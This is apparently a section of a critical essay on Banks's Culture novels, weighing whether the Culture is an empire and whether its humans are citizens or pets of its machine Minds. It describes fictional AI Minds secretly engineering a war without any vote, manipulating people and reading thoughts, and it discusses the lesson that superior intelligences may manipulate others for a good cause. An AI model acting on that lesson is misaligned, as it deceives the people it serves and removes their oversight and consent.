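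Heath then imagines that technology has solved all these practical problems. No culture would be more useful than another, so the most contagious one would win. He compares such a culture to a chain letter, which can spread widely without doing its readers any good. In his account, the Culture has won this contest, and it reproduces through Contact.

Heath also explains why the Culture's people need so badly to feel useful. He thinks choices lose their meaning when people can be anything and nothing they do is necessary. One solution is to make freedom itself a cause and spread it to other societies. This would explain why the Culture fought the Idirans so fiercely, since an Idiran victory would have destroyed its sense of purpose.

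Heath finds support in *Use of Weapons*, where a character called Beychae warns Zakalwe that the Culture may not be as disinterested as it claims. Beychae says it wants other people to be like itself and believes that machines should run every civilisation. Heath concludes that the "good guys" Contact helps to win are the side that shares the Culture's values. He compares the Culture with the Borg, the villains in *Star Trek* who forcibly absorb everyone they meet.

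The theory explains why intervention matters so much to people who already have everything. It doesn't show that they are wrong about their reasons, because a doctor may find a purpose in medicine and still cure patients. One reader commented on Heath's essay that every civilisation resembles the Borg by Heath's standard.

Heath's claim that the Culture's values no longer serve any practical purpose is also doubtful. Binder argues that the Culture became a great power mainly because it made its machines free citizens, and that its independent warships won the Idiran war. If so, the Culture beat the Idirans partly because its way of life worked better.

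### Empire without territory

Those who deny that the Culture is an empire usually argue that it takes no territory and collects no tribute. Banks said that one might as well call it "an agrarian commune" as an empire.

Norman accepts this defence if "empire" has its traditional meaning of a central people ruling a dominated periphery. The Culture has no capital or core territory, and it occupies only about five per cent of each region of the galaxy. He suggests that "commonwealth" would be a better word if the Culture's parts are equals.

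But Norman recognises that the critics who call the Culture an empire don't mean that kind of empire. Kerslake argues that it can dominate the galaxy just by being so attractive that others give up their identities to join. Norman replies that the Culture interferes only with societies that seriously harm others, and that it prefers to suppress slavery or genocide and leave the rest of a society's way of life alone. After the Idirans lost the war, only a few joined the Culture. Others went into exile or founded independent habitats.

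This is good evidence against Kerslake and against Heath's comparison with the Borg, but weaker evidence that the Culture gives up control. Norman also records that the new Idiran habitats were nominally non-military and watched by the Culture, and that the Idirans' computer network became "a Culture Mind in all but name".

A third meaning comes from *Empire* (2000), in which the political theorists Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri describe a global power with no centre or fixed borders. It spreads through networks until nobody is outside it. Norman sees a striking resemblance to *Consider Phlebas*, where a Culture citizen reflects that her society has no clear boundaries and "just fades away at the edges". But he objects that Hardt and Negri are writing about global capitalism, while the Culture has no markets or money. He suggests the term "utopian globalisation" instead, by analogy with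 movements that want to connect the world on fairer terms.

The Culture has abolished money, which removes one way of dominating people, but Norman's discussion of *Inversions* shows that it has others. Vosill, apparently a Culture agent, works as physician to the king of a country resembling early modern Europe. She treats the poor, argues against torture and leads her assistant to question what he has learned about class and women. When her enemies are about to rape and torture her, a hidden Culture weapon saves her. DeWar, her former friend, tells a child a story about two companions from a land of plenty who disagree about whether to help poorer tribes or leave them alone.

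Norman calls Vosill's conduct neutral because she takes no land and the Culture gains nothing from her work. That shows she isn't a colonist, but she is still trying to change a kingdom's ideas about class, sex and justice, which isn't neutral. Norman acknowledges that she brings "the potential for another kind of power". Her patients are better off, but the king never learns whom she represents.

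The Culture can therefore both rescue a society and rule it, which supports Damnjanović's view that utopia or empire is a false dilemma. Norman is right that the Culture isn't an empire if an empire has to profit from its subjects. But if a society becomes an empire by deciding another's future without asking, the Culture acted as one towards Azad and the Chelgrians, even if it meant well.

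## Are the humans citizens or pets of the Minds?

In his 1994 essay, Banks wrote that humans and drones "have a status somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". He was writing about starships, which weakens the quotation as support for the view that the Minds own the Culture. He had just compared a ship's Mind to a brain, and he begins the sentence by saying that a ship can run without any humans or drones aboard. Boucher and McAvan (2026), in *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction*, leave out the words about starships, so the remark reads as a description of life in the Culture.

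Most of the Culture's people live on Orbitals, and Banks says only that an Orbital's central machine runs the main systems or helps to run them. The remark also covers drones, so it separates the Minds from everyone else, rather than machines from humans.

Elsewhere in the essay, humans and machines live under much the same rules. If a parent mistreats a child, people close to the child may hold a small vote and supervise the upbringing, usually with a Mind's help. A machine with a dangerous personality must choose between redesign, a smaller role and exile. Humans take turns as liaison officers between the voters and the machines that carry out their decisions. But Banks adds that the levers of power are "extremely widely distributed, and very short", so no single citizen has much power.

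Damnjanović lists names that scholars have given the Culture. None of these names compares it to a zoo or its people to pets, although "totalitarian" suggests something worse.

### Why the Minds put up with people

In *Artificial intelligences and political organization*, Rumpala (2012) asks what happens to politics when intelligent machines manage a community's common affairs on anarchist principles. In the abstract, reprinted in full in P2P Foundation's *Ideas on Artificial intelligences and Political Organization*, Rumpala compares Banks's vision with several kinds of anarchism and concludes that the novels raise problems that go beyond all of them.

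Anarchists have mostly objected to rulers who rely on force, law or property. The Minds rarely need any of these within the Culture, because their power comes from doing the work better than anyone else could. Damnjanović, following Ollman, thinks a communist society would still need someone to coordinate its activities, and notes that artificial intelligences do this in the Culture. This administrative work also carries political influence, because whoever works out what is feasible affects what people think is worth voting for.

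Whether humans are citizens or pets therefore depends largely on why the Minds care about people at all. *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks’s Culture Series* (Fetlińska, 2018) tries to explain why they do, starting with how different the machines are from people. In *Excession*, a drone takes less than two seconds to check all its systems, scan its surroundings and reflect on its situation. To a drone, a month's wait feels like a string of life sentences. One machine in the novel calls humans "squidgy great slow lumps".

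Fetlińska then finds four things that people and the machines share. The machines have emotions, which drones display as coloured fields around their bodies, and even Minds feel fear and wounded pride. The machines also depend on their bodies. A Mind can amuse itself in imaginary universes with different laws of physics, but if someone switched it off it would be a lump of matter. Minds enjoy language and give themselves joke names such as *Serious Callers Only*. They also love stories, and ships gossip about how their former passengers' careers and relationships turned out. She argues that these likenesses lead the Minds to sympathise with people and therefore to look after them instead of getting rid of them.

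Her best evidence is a passage in *Look to Windward* about how civilisations build such machines. It would be foolish to make something much cleverer than yourself that hated you, so the Culture's machines keep some of their makers' character. The "perfect" machines, which Sublime almost at once, come from civilisations that tried to leave their own values out. A Mind seems to inherit from people whatever keeps it interested in the material world.

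The passage explains why the Minds stay, but it doesn't show that their likeness to humans makes them kind. Dogs also have feelings and bodies, and their owners understand them fairly well. People share all four of Fetlińska's traits with one another and have still kept slaves. The passage suggests a simpler explanation, that the Minds are kind because the people who first built them were kind, or at least wanted kind machines. A cruel species could presumably build machines that resembled it just as closely. Since machines have designed the Culture's machines for nearly all its history, humans now rely on the Minds to keep passing the kindness down.

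Fetlińska herself notices a further difficulty in that a Mind needs the same ability to sympathise with people as to manipulate them. Psychologists call this ability to work out what others think and feel a theory of mind. Special Circumstances used it to trap Gurgeh through his pride.

In *Excession*, the ship *Sleeper Service* carries thousands of people in suspended animation and poses their bodies in scenes from famous paintings and battles. It always asks their permission first, which treats them more like citizens than pets, but it still has a control over their bodies that few citizens would expect anyone to have.

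### A war without a vote

The excession of the novel's title is a black sphere that appears in space and resists every attempt to examine it. An informal group of Minds called the Interesting Time Gang takes charge of the Culture's response. The Affront, a species famous for its cruelty, wants the sphere too and steals Culture warships to get it. Minds have lured the Affront into the theft to give the Culture an excuse for war, because they think they have a moral duty to end the Affront's cruelty. Fetlińska attributes the plot to the gang as a whole. Boucher and McAvan describe two camps of Minds, one curious about the sphere and the other intent on trapping the Affront.

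Either way, no citizen voted on it. The whole Culture had voted on whether to fight the Idiran war, but this time a few Minds decided that a war was right and set about arranging one. Fetlińska quotes the critic David Pattie, who says of the human characters that the main plot "is played out over their heads by the Minds". The main human characters are largely occupied with an old love affair, which matters to the crisis only because a ship takes an interest in it. The *Sleeper Service* has the fleet that can stop the stolen warships, but agrees to help only if a man called Genar-Hofoen comes aboard to meet Dajeil, a former lover who has lived there in retreat for forty years. The ship had encouraged their affair and blames itself for how it ended.

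The plotters in *Excession* deceived other Minds as well as humans, so a defender of the Culture could reply that the conspiracy was against all the citizens and shows nothing particular about the position of humans. That is partly right, but the other Minds were able to investigate and resist, while ordinary humans did not know there was anything to resist. If the Minds' good behaviour ever fails, only other Minds can do much about it.

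The love affair provides a better defence against the charge that the humans are pets. Dajeil tells the ship's avatar, the humanlike body through which the ship speaks to her, that she doesn't want to see Genar-Hofoen. The avatar protests that it brought him just for her, then curls up in its seat and hugs its knees. Although the ship bargained with the most powerful Minds in the Culture to get him there, it has to plead with Dajeil to see him.

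Citizens can also leave, as the Peace faction did, a freedom that pets lack. Banks writes that anyone who renounces the Culture loses its technology, and that Contact supervises their arrival elsewhere so that they don't start with too great an advantage. But leaving is a drastic way to object to a single decision, and citizens can't use it to protest a plot they don't know about.

### Do the Minds make their own citizens?

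Jacobs describes the Culture's philosophy as liberalism on the largest possible scale, but he thinks nobody can understand it without understanding the Minds. The Minds provide the abundance that lets everyone live as they please, and they also monitor people to make sure they are content. People can tell them to stop listening, and the Minds seem to comply, at least for a while.

More worryingly for a liberal, the Minds invented Marain, the Culture's language, to shape how its speakers think. In *The Player of Games*, a drone notices that Gurgeh's personality changes when he speaks only the language of Azad. He starts to play the empire's game in the Culture's style only after he has spoken Marain again for a while.

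Yet the same Minds misjudge outsiders badly, as they did with the Chelgrians. Jacobs infers that their power is "largely the power of control". They can predict people who speak their language and use their drugs, but are much worse at predicting anyone else. If so, the Culture's citizens can safely do whatever they want because the Minds have already influenced their desires.

This is a serious objection, but the Minds' control at home is less complete than Jacobs supposes. Dajeil is a Culture citizen, and her ship misjudged her. Jacobs himself gives another example from *Look to Windward*, in which the Chelgrian composer Ziller is about to present a new work on an Orbital. Anyone could have a perfect virtual version, but more people want to be there in person than there are seats. They more or less reinvent money to get tickets, inviting people they can't stand to dinner and even agreeing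 to go camping with them. The Orbital's Mind finds this "romantically barbaric". The Mind sounds a little like an owner enjoying a cat's antics, but the people thought of the trading themselves. Their behavior also fits Heath's view that they lack a purpose.

*The Culture Novels as a Dystopia*, a forum essay from September 2025, takes the suspicion much further. The blogger deliberately reads the novels against their obvious meaning and finds the Culture's people strangely alike. Special Circumstances has to look outside the Culture when it needs a sociopath, even though the Culture has trillions of people. Nobody uses the Culture's technology to raise an army of clones with the same beliefs, though anyone could. The blogger concludes that the Minds must be controlling the population through brilliant propaganda or, more probably, altered genes.

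The blogger also does not accept that the Minds are good because they are intelligent, since the novels contain other superintelligent machines with different values. This fits the passage in *Look to Windward* about makers and their machines. The blogger thinks the Minds police one another by watching for trouble and using force, while the humans are "closer to pets than independent agents".

The blogger refuses to consider that Banks might have arranged things for the sake of the story, but that is the most likely reason humans do so much of Special Circumstances' work. Fetlińska suggests that readers might feel lost without human characters. The blogger also used an AI tool to brush up on *Excession*, and a reader noticed that the essay mentioned a ship the tool had made up. The blogger deleted it, but the essay's other claims about that novel deserve some caution.

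One reader replied that in *Look to Windward* two groups argue for centuries over a huge cable-car system. That shows people in the Culture do disagree, though the stakes in this case are fairly low. Another argued that every lasting society has to rule out some values, since it can't let a cult raise an army to exterminate everyone else. The same reader added that if doctors could prevent sociopathy, they would probably improve the lives of the people who would have had it. This largely answers the point about clones, but it doesn't settle who should decide which traits to remove.

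The reader also accepted that the humans have lost control but thought they were better off. The reader argued that someone whose life depended on beating Garry Kasparov at chess would let a chess program choose the moves, and that a Culture in which humans made the final decisions would have lost the Idiran war. The comparison works as long as the human chooses the goal, but in *Excession* the Minds decide to go to war as well as how to fight.

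A reader who agreed that humans are pets pointed to the *Grey Area*, a ship in *Excession* that reads people's thoughts. The other Minds consider this about the worst thing a Mind can do. They shun the ship and call it "Meatfucker", but they don't stop it, so even the privacy of a person's thoughts depends on the Minds choosing to respect it.

Other readers argued about death. Most people in the Culture die after about four centuries, although they could live indefinitely. One reader found this so odd that they suspected the Minds had engineered it. Another replied that the Culture has already removed the outside causes of misery, so when people say they have had enough, it has to believe them. The reply doesn't rule out the suspicion, but it points to an important difference between the Culture's people and pets, whose owners usually decide when to have them put down.

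### The Culture in Silicon Valley

Boucher and McAvan ask why some of the most powerful people in technology, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos, admire a socialist's novels. They also quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called the series "the best picture of a post-AGI future". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people in every area. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that "The Culture's values are a winning strategy".

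They argue that these readers have missed the irony, and that the novels hold utopia and dystopia in balance and leave readers to judge. This is close to calling the novels critical utopias. They point to the epilogue of *Excession*, which reveals that the sphere was testing whether the Culture was ready to meet a higher civilisation, and that the Culture failed. The sphere then leaves, without treating the Culture as the Culture treated the Affront. Readers who notice the irony will see this as a criticism of the Minds' plot, but those who miss it may learn only that superior intelligences are entitled to manipulate inferior ones for a good cause.

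Special Circumstances is central to Boucher and McAvan's argument. They connect it with the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who joined the Nazi party and defined the sovereign as whoever decides when an emergency justifies suspending the normal rules. Special Circumstances breaks the Culture's rules to protect the Culture. Without the irony, they argue, it becomes a licence for a technological elite to do harm now, and to bypass democracy, for the sake of a wonderful future that only the elite can foresee.

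This is a good account of how someone could misuse the novels, but the evidence that technology leaders do read them this way is weaker. It is largely expressions of admiration, which don't show that anyone wants to rule by exception. Amodei's essay, as Boucher and McAvan quote it, connects the Culture's values with the rule of law and democracy. They also add that science fiction has not simply determined what technology leaders do. Their reading of Banks doesn't depend on their low estimate of current AI, which is out of date. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra et al. (October 2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the right final answer in 49 of 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics.

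They also make Special Circumstances sound worse than it is. They say it aims to set hostile civilisations back technologically, but in *Matter* a Culture envoy secretly does the opposite. Banks himself loved the Culture with very little irony, so admiring it can't be a misreading in itself, though admirers who overlook its socialism are harder to excuse.

Boucher and McAvan think billionaires can make use of the novels partly because Banks treats machine intelligence as "equivalent to, or better than, human life", and not only because some people read him carelessly. Fetlińska praises him for much the same thing. She admires the Culture for no longer putting humans at the centre of everything and calls Banks's outlook egalitarian.

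Treating machines as equals differs from treating them as superiors. In Banks's essay, every citizen has one vote, and destroying a machine's personality counts as murder, just as killing a human does. Giving a drone the same protection does not lower the worth of humans. Some machines do think highly of themselves, but when the Mind in *Look to Windward* says that Minds are "close to gods, and on the far side", it is describing their powers. Some Minds in the same novel would give up their own lives to protect humans, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought human lives were worth less.

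Boucher and McAvan are more convincing when they worry about power. Even Fetlińska describes the humans of *Excession* as having "absolutely no impact on the surrounding reality", which is an odd position for the citizens of an egalitarian society. The Culture's humans have the rights of citizens, and the Minds nearly always respect those rights, but the humans could not defend them if the Minds stopped.
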